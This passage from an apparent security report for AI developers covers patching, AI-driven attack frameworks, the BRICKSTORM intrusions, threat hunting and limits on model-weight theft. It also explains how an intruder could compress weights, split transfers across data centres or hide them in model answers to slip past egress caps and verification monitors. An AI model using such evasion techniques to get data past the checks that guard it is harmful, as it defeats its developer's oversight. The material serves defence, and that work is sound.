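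| Scheduler on the training cluster | Yes | No | 40% | Restrict access today and patch at the next planned stop, within 14 days |
| Staff canteen website on an outside host | No | Yes | 1% | Patch in the monthly update |
| File server that no longer receives fixes | Yes | No | 30% | Isolate it today and replace it within 60 days |

A developer that ranked flaws only by EPSS would reasonably put the notebook server ahead of the scheduler and the file server. But it might leave the scheduler unfixed for too long, because the scheduler's score of 40 per cent does not reflect that it can start programs on every machine in the training cluster.

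Neither the catalogue nor EPSS covers flaws in programs the developer wrote for itself, because those flaws have no catalogue number. The developer has to find them through its own tests or by paying outsiders to look.

Installing a fix does not remove an intruder who is already inside. CISA's guidance for the most urgent cases therefore sets a timetable that starts when a flaw enters the catalogue. Staff have two hours to work out which systems are affected. Within the first day, they save the contents of the machines' memory, which a restart would erase, and then install the fix. They spend the second day looking for signs of unauthorised access and report by the end of the third. A developer that installs the fix before saving memory may destroy the only evidence of how far an intruder got.

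### Exceptions, isolation and replacement

Patching very fast also has risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Developers can limit such accidents by updating a few machines first and watching them for a few hours before updating the rest. For an exposed gateway that attackers are already exploiting, a few hours is about the longest sensible wait.

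Training clusters are the most expensive systems to stop for patching. Training programs save their progress at intervals in files called checkpoints, so stopping just after one is saved loses little work, but the processors sit idle. If 10,000 processors cost $2 an hour each, a six-hour stop costs $120,000. If postponing the fix until the run ends would add a 0.1 per cent chance of a theft that costs the developer $200 million, the expected loss is $200,000, and it is cheaper to stop. If the cluster is well isolated and the added chance is only 0.01 per cent, the expected loss falls to $20,000, and it is cheaper to finish the run first.

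Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, so the developer also needs a rule about who decides when a patch or replacement can wait. The research team is a poor judge of its own exceptions because patching delays its work, while a theft may not affect it directly. Someone outside the team should approve each exception, which should have a named owner, a temporary protection and an end date. Without an end date, an exception made for one training run can easily continue through later ones.

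Until an outdated system can be patched or replaced, the usual protection is to isolate it. The developer removes the system from the internet, allows connections only through a monitored gateway, and deletes any credentials the system does not need. Under CISA's directive, taking a system off the internet can change the deadline for fixing it. Isolation works less well for systems that many people use every day, because each person's computer is another way in.

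Developers should retire products that no longer receive fixes, since any flaw found in them is permanent. PulseAugur's *China-linked hackers exploit old Microsoft IIS servers with AI-assisted detection*, a brief summary of research by the security company ReliaQuest, describes a group that broke into outdated Microsoft web servers running unsupported software and stayed there to spy. Makers usually announce the end of support well in advance, so a developer can budget for the replacement. Retiring a system also means closing its accounts and cancelling its keys, because attackers can use any that still work, as Midnight Blizzard did with an old account and an old application.

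### AI-run campaigns in 2026

In the second half of 2026, attackers began to use agentic offensive frameworks on a large scale. These are programs in which a language model chooses a step in an intrusion, carries it out, and uses the result to choose the next. Most of the well-known ones began as tools for authorised security testing.

Attackers used Cairn, an open-source AI penetration-testing framework, in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and gained access or took data at 10 of them. Unit 42 believes one person or a small team ran all the operations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*. Unit 42 judged with moderate confidence that they were meant to gather intelligence for China. The operator often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal, and the operations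 lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

Cairn mostly used familiar weaknesses: default passwords, faulty login checks, exposed cloud services and old, publicly known flaws. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks without making them more complex, and that patching still works. But patches for bought software would have done little at an industry standards body, where the attackers guessed dozens of passwords, or at a US teachers' union, where they got around the checks on creating an account. The operator had done some of the work beforehand, since one task started with a list of the target's VPN addresses and shared passwords.

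CISA issued an alert on 30 November that named Artex, Cairn and three similar tools. It had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure, but did not say how many. The agency said the tools change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' techniques or the flaws they target, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The New York Times reported that Artex typically bombards its targets with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws, as relayed by Hindustan Times.

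The FBI warned about Artex on 13 November. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The FBI considered Artex particularly good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. In one case, attackers compromised customers of a ConnectWise backup service and could then reach more than 2,250 of those customers' own clients. Attackers may now give an AI developer's old portal, built for a former contractor, the attention they used to save for the main website.

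Microsoft described the fastest case in December. An intruder entered an internet provider's server through a custom-built web application and was reading subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered. The intruder planted remote-control programs on three neighbouring servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Microsoft linked the attack to a tool called CyberStrikeAI but could not tell how the person and the AI divided the work.

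The case is good evidence of how quickly an intruder can move. It is weak evidence about old flaws, because Microsoft called the techniques familiar without saying that the application had missed an update. When the servers could not connect directly to the outside, the intruder built a route through another internal machine within minutes. A developer that blocks an old server's internet connection should therefore also restrict the server's connections to neighbouring machines.

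The campaign that used certificate logs is better evidence about old flaws. The attackers exploited React2Shell, a flaw in a popular web programming tool, about a year after the flaw became public. They stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and other secrets from over 400 organisations, and their searches included keys to AI services. The recovered records covered only ten days.

None of these reports is evidence that anyone breached a frontier developer. The reported victims were mostly manufacturers, public bodies, internet companies and campaign groups. Many may have had weaker defences than a large AI company, so their experience is more directly relevant to a developer's smaller partners.

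The tools are noisy for now, which makes them easier to detect than a patient spy, but detection may still come too late. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down a production system takes an hour. He recommends removing every service, feature and supplier connection that people do not need, but does not regard this as a substitute for faster patching.

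### How the number of unpatched systems changes the risk

Each unpatched system adds to the risk of intrusion, just as each partner does, which supports Roth's advice. Suppose each unpatched system has a 5 per cent chance of compromise in any week, independently of the others. With ten such systems, the chance that an intruder gets into at least one in a week is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If the developer patches or retires eight of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95^2, or about 10 per cent.

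The time to patch matters just as much. The table compares CISA's shortest deadline of one week with Verizon's median of 43 days, using the same 5 per cent.

| Time unpatched | Ten systems | Two systems |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 20% | 4% |
| 7 days | 40% | 10% |
| 43 days | 96% | 47% |

If a developer cuts its systems from ten to two but takes 43 days to patch the remaining two, an intruder would still have almost an even chance of getting in.

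Like partners, the systems are not independent in practice. If all ten are gateways of the same model with the same flaw, they may all be compromised together or not at all. The chance of any compromise in a week would then be 5 per cent instead of 40, but the intruder would get all ten systems. The average is half a system compromised per week in either case.

An intruder can also compromise different systems together, because the first one often contains passwords or network connections that lead to the others. The intruder at the internet provider learned how to reach the neighbouring servers by reading the first server's settings. Two unpatched systems on the same network can therefore be more dangerous than ten that are not connected to each other.

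The weekly chance also changes over time. It may be close to zero while a flaw is unknown, then jump within hours when someone publishes a demonstration or adds the flaw to a tool like Artex. A developer that patches everything on the first Monday of the month would have a good average but could still be exposed throughout the week when the risk is highest. Developers therefore need staff who can patch internet-facing systems on any day, including holidays.

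## Finding intruders who have been inside for months

An intruder who enters through a zero-day or signs in with a stolen password can stay for a year or more without setting off an alarm, however quickly the developer patches. Finding them takes threat hunting, in which staff assume that an intruder has got past the defences and search for evidence.

### How intruders stay hidden

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software reports suspicious behaviour on laptops and ordinary servers. It usually cannot run on edge devices, storage devices or other appliances that come with a closed system from their maker.

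The best-documented recent case of intruders hiding on appliances involves BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder return to a machine and control it remotely). *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes what Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant, learned from investigating it. The intruders installed BRICKSTORM on appliances from several makers. Security teams often leave such devices out of their inventories and do not collect their logs.

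The intruders signed in to other systems with real credentials to avoid raising suspicion. They took some of the credentials from a password vault and found others written into a script.

The intruders also kept their visible activity short. In one log that Google published, an intruder created an account on a management server, used it to install BRICKSTORM and deleted the account within 13 minutes. One copy of the backdoor had a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead. The intruders installed that copy after the victim had begun investigating, so they were evidently watching the investigation and planning to outlast it.

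Finally, the intruders kept several ways back in. They typically worked through one infected appliance and held two or more others in reserve, so a victim who cleaned only the busiest one would not have shut them out.

### What Google reported in September 2025

Mandiant began responding to BRICKSTORM intrusions at US organisations in March 2025. Most of the victims it described were legal and technology firms, outsourcing companies that run business processes for others, and providers of software as a service (SaaS), which customers use over the internet.

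The intruders had gone undetected for 393 days on average. Mandiant often could not tell how they had entered, because the logs from that time no longer existed. In at least one case they had exploited a zero-day, and the remaining evidence suggested that they had entered through edge devices and other remote-access equipment.

The intruders moved from the appliances to virtualisation servers. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and one physical server can run many of them. VMware's ESXi runs virtual machines and its vCenter manages them, so a vCenter administrator can copy any machine it manages. In at least two cases, the intruders copied machines that held passwords or checked employees' logins. They read the copied disks as files without switching the copies on, so the security software on them never started. In Google's example log, the intruder destroyed the copy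 28 minutes after starting to make it.

A frontier developer that runs its office systems on virtual machines could lose data in the same way. Someone who controls the management server could copy the disk of a code server or a password vault without signing in to either.

The intruders often targeted the email of particular people, including software developers, system administrators and people who worked on matters of economic or intelligence interest to China. Like Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft, they used applications with permission to read employees' mailboxes. In several cases they also signed in to internal code repositories and downloaded whole projects. At an AI developer, both the email and the code would probably contain algorithmic insights.

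Google concluded with high confidence that the group targeted SaaS providers to reach their customers' systems or the data that the providers held for those customers. It also thought, with less confidence, that the group targeted legal services mainly for information about US national security and international trade, and technology firms for intellectual property that could help it develop new zero-days. Google inferred these aims from the intruders' choice of victims and files. An AI developer could be exposed through its law firm or a SaaS provider even if the group had no particular interest in AI.

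Google was more cautious about who the intruders were, attributing the intrusions to UNC5221 and closely related clusters that Google suspected of links to China. A cluster is a set of intrusions that analysts group by shared tools and methods, and it may not correspond to a single organisation.

### The CISA advisory and the 2026 follow-up

Government agencies attributed the activity more firmly. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), published in December with the US National Security Agency and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, assessed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using the malware. The victims were mainly government bodies and IT organisations, and CISA had investigated one of the intrusions itself.

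| Date | What the intruders did |
|---|---|
| Unknown | Placed remote-control code on a web server, by an unknown route |
| 11 April 2024 | Used the web server to reach a login server in the outer part of the network, and copied its account database |
| 12 April 2024 | Reached a login server in the internal network |
| Later in April 2024 | Used a managed service provider's credentials, taken from the internal account database, to reach vCenter and install BRICKSTORM |
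| At least until 3 September 2025 | Kept access through BRICKSTORM |

Nobody knows when the intruders first reached the web server, but they were inside the victim's network for at least 510 days. There they found credentials belonging to a managed service provider, an outside partner that runs a customer's IT systems, so they did not need to breach the provider itself. Tighter limits on the provider's account might have kept them out of vCenter.

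The intruders also copied cryptographic keys from a server that confirms employees' identities to other services. Such keys can let a thief forge logins, so changing every password without replacing the keys could still have left a victim exposed.

CISA officials would not say whether the campaign had affected US federal agencies, according to The Record's *CISA, NSA warn of China’s BRICKSTORM malware after incident response efforts*. The security company CrowdStrike reported one intrusion dating back to 2023 and said it had repeatedly seen the hackers gather data to prepare it for exfiltration.

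*From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, February 2026) described a related cluster that Google calls UNC6201. Since at least mid-2024, the cluster had exploited a zero-day in Dell RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines, a data-recovery product that came with a built-in administrator password. Even a customer who installed every update promptly would have been vulnerable for more than a year. The intruders moved from the virtualisation servers to the victims' internal systems and SaaS accounts. Google could not confirm how they had first entered the networks.

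In September 2025 the intruders replaced BRICKSTORM on the Dell appliances with a new backdoor, GRIMBOLT. Ukhanov and colleagues did not know whether this was a planned upgrade or a reaction to the investigations. A search for BRICKSTORM files alone could have missed the new program. But GRIMBOLT contacted the same outside server as the copy of BRICKSTORM it replaced, so someone who knew the server's address could have found both in the network's traffic records.

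The Hacker News (2026) reported in June on another intrusion, which the security company Volexity discovered in September 2025 on a victim's Egnyte file-storage system. Volexity calls the group VerdantBamboo and says it overlaps with Google's UNC5221, Microsoft's Clay Typhoon and CrowdStrike's Warp Panda. MITRE ATT&CK's *BRICKSTORM* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, links the BRICKSTORM backdoor to five named groups. Companies define these groups from different evidence, so they may not be five separate organisations. Finding BRICKSTORM on a machine is therefore good evidence of a spying operation but does not establish which group is responsible.

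None of these accounts names an AI developer as a victim. That is weak evidence that AI developers were not breached, because Google and Volexity withheld their clients' names, and the technology firms or SaaS providers could include an AI company.

### Why the average is 393 days and the median is 14

*M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's yearly report on the intrusions it investigates, puts the global median dwell time at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026). The average for BRICKSTORM intrusions is 28 times the 2025 median.

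Most of the difference comes from which cases each figure covers. The average covers one campaign by spies who wanted to stay hidden, while the median covers all of Mandiant's cases, including ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the attackers informed the victim in 44 per cent of ransomware cases. Dwell time in those cases can be short even if the victim's defences are poor, because the attacker reveals the intrusion.

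The two statistics also treat long cases differently. Suppose a company investigates ten intrusions with dwell times of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 16, 25, 60, 300 and 500 days. The median is 14 days, midway between the fifth and sixth cases. The mean is 93 days, because the two longest cases account for most of the total. If those two belong to one spying campaign, the campaign's average is 400 days.

Mandiant's median for espionage cases alone was 122 days, which is a closer comparison for BRICKSTORM. The median was the same for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. These cases are relevant to AI developers that hire remote contractors.

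The average and the medians exclude intruders whom nobody has found, so the true dwell times of the best spies are probably longer. The figures can also rise when defenders improve, because a successful hunt may uncover a two-year-old intrusion. Mandiant attributes the latest increase mainly to the number of espionage and North Korean worker cases.

A developer worried about intrusions by states should keep logs long enough, and search back far enough, to cover the 393-day and 510-day cases. If it planned around the 14-day median instead, it could reasonably conclude that a month of logs was enough.

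### How to hunt

Many victims still learn of an intrusion from someone else. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, outsiders informed the victim 34 per cent of the time and the attackers did so 14 per cent of the time. A developer that wants to find intruders itself can follow six steps:

1. List every appliance, including those that staff believe they have retired.
2. Send the appliances' logs to a separate store.
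3. Search for traces of known malware.
4. Search for suspicious behaviour, whatever program caused it.
5. Check backups and virtual machines.
6. Remove every foothold at the same time.

Yoder and colleagues suggest starting the first step with appliances that every company has, then asking each team about more specialised ones. At an AI developer, these may include training-cluster storage and network equipment that the security team has never handled. Staff then look for live network addresses that do not appear in EDR reports, which can reveal forgotten trial products as well as laptops that should have EDR but don't.

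The log store has to be separate because intruders erase records on the machines they control. It should allow new entries but not changes to old ones. Mandiant also recommends an alert when a device's logs stop arriving. Staff should test the logging, for example by signing in to each appliance and checking that the sign-in appears in the store.

In the third step, searching for exact copies of known files is unlikely to find this group, because Google had not seen it reuse a BRICKSTORM file, or an internet address used to control the backdoor, against a second victim. Scans for more general patterns in the code work better, and several of Mandiant's clients found BRICKSTORM by running them on backups, but CISA warns against relying on such scans alone.

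The fourth step does not depend on recognising the malware. The table below adapts some of Google's suggested searches and adds innocent explanations an investigator should consider.

| Behaviour | Why it is suspicious | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| An appliance connects to an internet address that its maker does not control | Appliances normally connect only to get updates and report crashes | The maker has moved its update service to another company's servers |
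| An appliance signs in to a Windows computer | Few appliances need to | A VPN gateway is looking up a user, or a security scanner is running |
| Someone copies a virtual machine that holds passwords, then deletes the copy | The copy gives access to the passwords without a login | An administrator is testing a recovery plan |
| An account on a management server appears and disappears within minutes | Intruders used such an account to install BRICKSTORM | A supplier is doing maintenance |
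| An application reads a few important people's email over many days | Intruders used applications to read selected mailboxes | The legal department is collecting documents |

The intruders worked mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is roughly the office day in Beijing and the evening and night in California. A Californian developer could start by examining virtual machines copied during those hours. It should also examine those copied at other times, since an intruder can easily work outside those hours.

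Searches for suspicious behaviour produce many false alarms. Suppose a search for appliance sign-ins flags 300 events a month, and 290 of them come from a VPN gateway and a security scanner doing their normal work. Excluding those leaves ten to check by hand. The exclusion should cover only sign-ins that match the expected account, device and destination, because an intruder who controls the gateway could use the same account to reach other computers.

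Backups may preserve evidence that the intruder has deleted. In several cases, intruders had removed BRICKSTORM from the live machine, and investigators found it only in backups. CISA reports that intruders also create hidden virtual machines. Staff can look for these by comparing the virtual machines running on each physical server with the list in the management software.

### Removing every foothold together

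If staff clean infected machines one at a time, an intruder who is watching can return through a machine the staff have not found. The BRICKSTORM malware can also reinstall itself if something interrupts it. Investigators should therefore work out how far the intrusion extends before they start cleaning machines. They should discuss it on phones and accounts outside the company's network, because the intruder may be reading administrators' email.

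On the chosen day, staff disconnect all the infected machines and rebuild them from clean copies. They also end active sessions and replace every password, token and key that the intruders could have copied, including those of partners. Restarting an appliance is not enough, since the intruders changed its startup files so that the backdoor would run again. Staff should watch closely for months afterwards, in case they missed a backdoor timed to activate later.

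Waiting to map every foothold gives the intruder more time to steal. A delay of a few days may be acceptable if the intruder is only reading old email. If the intruder starts to copy model weights, the developer should cut the connection immediately, even though it may then have to search again for footholds it missed.

### What 90 days of logs leave out

Many companies delete logs after 90 days. If such a company discovers an intrusion on its 393rd day, it has no logs from the first 303 days and cannot reconstruct what happened in them, including the entry itself. It may never learn how the intruder got in, and the same route could still be open.

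It also cannot determine what the intruder took during those ten months. Mandiant warns that a victim in this position may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so. For an AI developer, that could mean treating every research document the intruder could reach as stolen. The amount of data the intruder could have taken in that time depends on the developer's egress limits, which cap outgoing data.

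| Logs kept for | Days missing from a 393-day intrusion | Days missing from a 510-day intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 303 | 420 |
| 180 days | 213 | 330 |
| 365 days | 28 | 145 |
| 730 days | 0 | 0 |

Mandiant advises companies to keep administrative logs from network devices for at least a year. In the average BRICKSTORM case, a company that kept them for exactly a year would lose the logs from the first 28 days of the intrusion, which are the most useful for finding the entry point. Keeping logs for two years would cover both cases in the table, though perhaps not the intrusion that CrowdStrike traced to 2023.

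These figures assume that the company stops deleting logs on the day it discovers the intruder. If automatic deletion continues for the first 30 days of the investigation, another 30 days of evidence disappear. Stopping the deletion should be one of the first things investigators do.

Storing logs is usually affordable. For example, 500 appliances that each produce 200 megabytes of logs a day would produce 73 terabytes in two years. At $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them would cost $1,460 a month. Making old logs quick to search costs more, and large collections of employee records raise privacy concerns and can help an intruder who reaches them. A developer can reduce these costs and risks by keeping sign-ins, administrative changes and connection records for two years and deleting bulkier or more personal data sooner.

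Other evidence can fill some of the gaps. Windows servers keep a separate record of connections that often goes back much further than their ordinary logs. Old backups can also help date an infection. If the March backup of an appliance is clean and the April backup contains the backdoor, the intruder probably installed it between the two. Investigators still might not know how the intruder reached the appliance.

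### What a clean result means

The Stack reported that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expected many organisations that hunted for this hacking group to find that it had been in their networks for some time. A developer that hunts and finds nothing has reason to worry less, but how much less depends on where it looked and how likely the search was to detect an intruder there.

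Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a skilled spy is in its network. If its hunt would find such a spy 70 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 3 per cent (0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9)). If the hunt covers only computers with EDR and would find the spy 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a quick scan for known BRICKSTORM files should provide little reassurance.

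A developer can estimate what share of intruders its hunters would find by hiring testers to imitate a patient intruder, without telling the hunters where to look. If the hunters find seven of ten harmless programs the testers placed on appliances, 70 per cent is a reasonable first estimate for intruders who behave like the testers. That estimate may be too high for a state-linked group with better tools.

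A second hunt is more useful if different people run it, with a fresh inventory and a different set of searches. If the first hunt missed an intruder because an appliance was not on the inventory, another hunt using the same inventory will miss the same intruder. If two hunts each have a 30 per cent chance of missing an intruder, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time if their misses are independent, and more often if they share the same gaps.

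## Limiting how much an intruder can take

If a hunt misses an intruder, the developer can still limit how much the intruder steals. Some defences restrict what someone inside the network can open, copy or send out, so they work however the intruder got in. They are more effective at protecting model weights than other assets.

### Fewer copies, two approvals and narrow interfaces

Copies of the weights tend to accumulate. Training programs save checkpoints, cloud hosts keep a copy in each data centre that serves the model, and researchers put copies on test servers. For example, a 60-day training run that saves a checkpoint every six hours produces 240 copies, and the last few are almost as valuable as the finished model. If the developer keeps only the latest five checkpoints, in one guarded store, an intruder has far fewer places to look. The developer also needs a backup elsewhere, which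 it can encrypt, and it can store the key separately. A developer that serves customers through several cloud hosts, as Anthropic does, still needs working copies at each of them.

Two-person approval protects the remaining copies of the weights from a single stolen account or dishonest employee. In the version that Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes, an employee who needs the weights signs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to approve that request. The permission expires after a limited time.

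Suppose 50 employees can request access and approve one another's requests, and each account has an independent 1 per cent chance of compromise in a year. An intruder has about a 39 per cent chance of getting at least one account, but only about a 9 per cent chance of getting at least two. Requiring a colleague's approval helps less if approvers are careless. An intruder with one account can send a plausible request to a busy colleague, and someone who approves dozens of routine requests a day will probably stop reading them.

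Requiring approval does not stop an intruder who controls a server that runs the model, because that server loads the weights automatically. Narrow interfaces reduce the number of people and programs with direct access to such servers. Through a narrow interface, a researcher can send inputs to the model and receive answers or measurements, but has no command for copying the weights. The interface also has to limit the size of its results. Researchers who study a model's inner workings may want to export large tables of internal values, and an intruder could use the same function to export the weights.

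### Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use

Ordinary encryption stops protecting the weights once a processor decrypts them to calculate with them. Confidential computing covers much of that gap in four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor.
2. When a server starts, the processor records which software has loaded and signs the record with a key that only it can use.
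3. A separate system, which the developer controls, checks the record. It sends the key to the weights only if the software is an approved version.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the machine's other programs, including its operating system, cannot read.

An intruder with a cloud administrator's powers would then find only encrypted data. A flaw in the approved software could still expose the weights, and so could physical tampering. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, so it is more of a risk from dishonest staff at a cloud host than from someone who breaks in over the internet.

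The 2026 field-wide research agenda by Gekker and colleagues treats secure hardware as unfinished. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which security projects mattered most. Confidential computing for model weights, code and data ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof secure weight module ranked eighth.

The module would be a specialised device that protects weights against theft or misuse even if someone tries to open it. Banks already use similar devices for cryptographic keys. The key stays inside, and the device returns only the results of calculations. A key takes up less than a kilobyte, but a weight module would have to protect terabytes and work with processors that read them many times a second. Gekker and colleagues describe the module as something to design and build, so a developer cannot yet plan to buy one. Formal verification,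 ranked ninth, means proving mathematically that a system cannot take certain actions, such as sending out data without authorisation. The rankings reflect expert opinion on what is worth building and are not evidence that any of it works.

An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so an intruder cannot send anything out directly. Isolation suits stored checkpoints and some training, though it slows research. Outside users need access to a public model, so its developer cannot isolate it completely.

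A developer can isolate a model inside a network if all the model's users are inside that network. Anthropic serves a version of Claude for national security work through Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret data. Users need a security clearance and must work from approved networks. Anthropic does not currently monitor how these users use the model, so it would depend heavily on the people who run those networks to notice an intruder.

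### How low an egress limit has to be

Equipment outside the model servers should enforce the egress limit (the cap on outgoing data), because an intruder who controls a server could remove a limit set there.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes, and the limit is 20 gigabytes a day. An intruder who uses the whole allowance needs 2,000 ÷ 20 = 100 days to copy them. The BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average, long enough to copy the weights almost four times. For a single copy to take longer than 393 days, the limit must be below 2,000 ÷ 393, or about 5.1 gigabytes a day. That is about half a megabit per second, slower than most home internet connections.

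Some intruders stay much longer than average. For one who stays 510 days, as in the case CISA investigated, the limit has to be below 3.9 gigabytes a day. An intruder usually needs weeks or months to reach the weights, though, which leaves less time to copy them.

Better detection allows a higher limit. If monitoring would reliably detect the copying within 30 days, a limit below about 67 gigabytes a day is enough to keep the intruder from taking the whole file before then. Without detection, a limit only delays the theft, since any limit above zero eventually lets the whole file through. The developer can also track the total data sent to each destination over several months, which may expose a slow transfer that looks normal on any one day.

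### Compression and splitting

An intruder can compress a model's weights before sending them out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports that intruders could shrink weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, partly because they can accept slow and expensive decompression.

| Size after compression | Time to copy at 20 GB a day | Limit that makes copying take 393 days |
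|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (none) | 100 days | 5.1 GB a day |
| 125 GB (16 times smaller) | About 6 days | 0.32 GB a day |
| 20 GB (100 times smaller) | 1 day | 0.05 GB a day |

A developer that bases its limit on the size of the original file could be wrong by a factor of 100, because an intruder could compress the weights before taking them. Compression takes computing power inside the protected system, so unexplained heavy processor use may reveal the intruder. A cautious developer would still base its limit on the smallest version of the model that an intruder would want.

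Intruders can also take parts of the file from several data centres at once. If thirteen data centres each have a limit of 5.1 gigabytes a day, their combined limit is about 66 gigabytes, and an intruder inside all of them could copy the uncompressed weights in 30 days. The developer has to set a single combined limit for all the data centres that hold the same model, which leaves each one about 0.4 gigabytes a day. Keeping fewer copies gives each data centre a larger share.

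*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which an attacker controls 10,000 servers and each leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights, or 200 megabytes for a 2-terabyte model. Even if each server could send only 5.1 gigabytes a day, the attacker would have all the weights in less than an hour, probably before anyone could respond. The shared limit therefore has to stop excess traffic automatically.

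### Hiding weights in the model's answers

Answers to customers have to leave the data centre, and a busy service sends out far more data than a cap of 5.1 gigabytes a day would allow. For example, 100 million answers of 2,000 bytes each come to 200 gigabytes, and the cap would let out only about 2.5 million of them. The developer can apply the cap to all other traffic and send answers through a separate gateway that accepts only text. An intruder who controls a model server might then try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography.

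Filters for long strings of numbers or unusual text catch only crude attempts to hide data in a model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model would have produced a given answer. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines those choices. If a trusted server runs the same model with the same input and seed, it should produce almost the same answer. An intruder has to change some of those choices to hide data.

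A gateway records every input, answer and seed. A separate verification server reruns a random sample, and the security team investigates large differences from the recorded answers. Small differences are normal, because processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work. The method therefore cannot block the channel completely, but it limits how much an intruder can hide without being noticed.

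Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters (individual weights). On one of the largest, it limited an undetected intruder to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. They calculate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1 terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent in one place (fewer than 10,000 per million checks) and as 0.01 per cent in another (100 per million).

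Compression weakens this protection too. In the example with 200 gigabytes of answers a day, 0.5 per cent is 1 gigabyte. At that rate, the intruder would need 2,000 days to take the full 2 terabytes, 125 days for a version 16 times smaller, and 20 days for one 100 times smaller.

The method also assumes that the intruder cannot tamper with the records or the verification server, cannot predict which answers the server will check, and has no other way to get data out. These are strong assumptions, and an intruder who has been in the network for a year may have found a way to break one of them. A developer should therefore run the verification server on a separate network with different administrators.

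A follow-up paper casts doubt on how well the 2025 method would work as an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, applied the method's published thresholds to four open models and raised an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. This rule raised a false alarm in at least 98 per cent of simulated honest streams of answers and caught none of the attacks by an intruder who did not know the seed. The test is somewhat harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the results for individual tokens, but a developer that used the rule this way would soon learn to ignore its alarms.

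Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead combine weak evidence from many answers. Their method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, as long as the prompts and the system stay similar to those used to calibrate it. It detected the intruder who lacked the seed in every simulated stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model.

An intruder who knew the seed and leaked data slowly was much harder to catch. On one model the method always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers, but on another it never caught a leak of 0.030. The results differed because the models' answers varied between runs by different amounts even when no data was being leaked, so a developer would have to test its own system. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers, but neither is evidence that Anthropic has deployed such a system.

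### What developers disclose

Anthropic announced its egress controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It called them preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. Anthropic said that building them had forced it to learn how data left its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to intrusions. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that an intruder would find it very difficult to steal model weights before being detected, and thought it might eventually have to keep weights on isolated networks.

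Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists egress controls first among ten notable protections for model weights. Anthropic no longer calls them preliminary, but it claims only that they make the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable", which is weaker than the goal it set in 2025. The report does not give a transfer rate, so outsiders cannot work out whether copying a model would take a day or a year.

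Anthropic listed the same ten controls in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which, so it is unclear whether egress limits are among the six. It also expected weights to become harder to protect as it added computers at providers whose security varied.

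Less is public about egress limits at the partners that host Anthropic's models. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent security controls and names nine examples, including access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders, but not egress limits. The list is not exhaustive, so partners may still have them. A limit on Anthropic's own systems would not slow an intruder who copies the weights from a partner's systems.

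Other developers mostly disclose general commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that each policy commits the developer to protecting model weights from more sophisticated thieves as models become more dangerous. OpenAI gave some detail in June 2024, saying that access to its research weights required approval from more than one person and that its research systems could connect only to approved internet addresses. Restricting addresses limits where data can go but not how much can be sent, so an intruder who took over an approved destination could still copy a large file quickly.

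### Why short secrets are harder to protect

Egress limits protect weights because weights are large, so the limits do little to protect anything small. The next table shows how long some illustrative thefts would take at a steady 5.1 gigabytes a day.

| What the intruder takes | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
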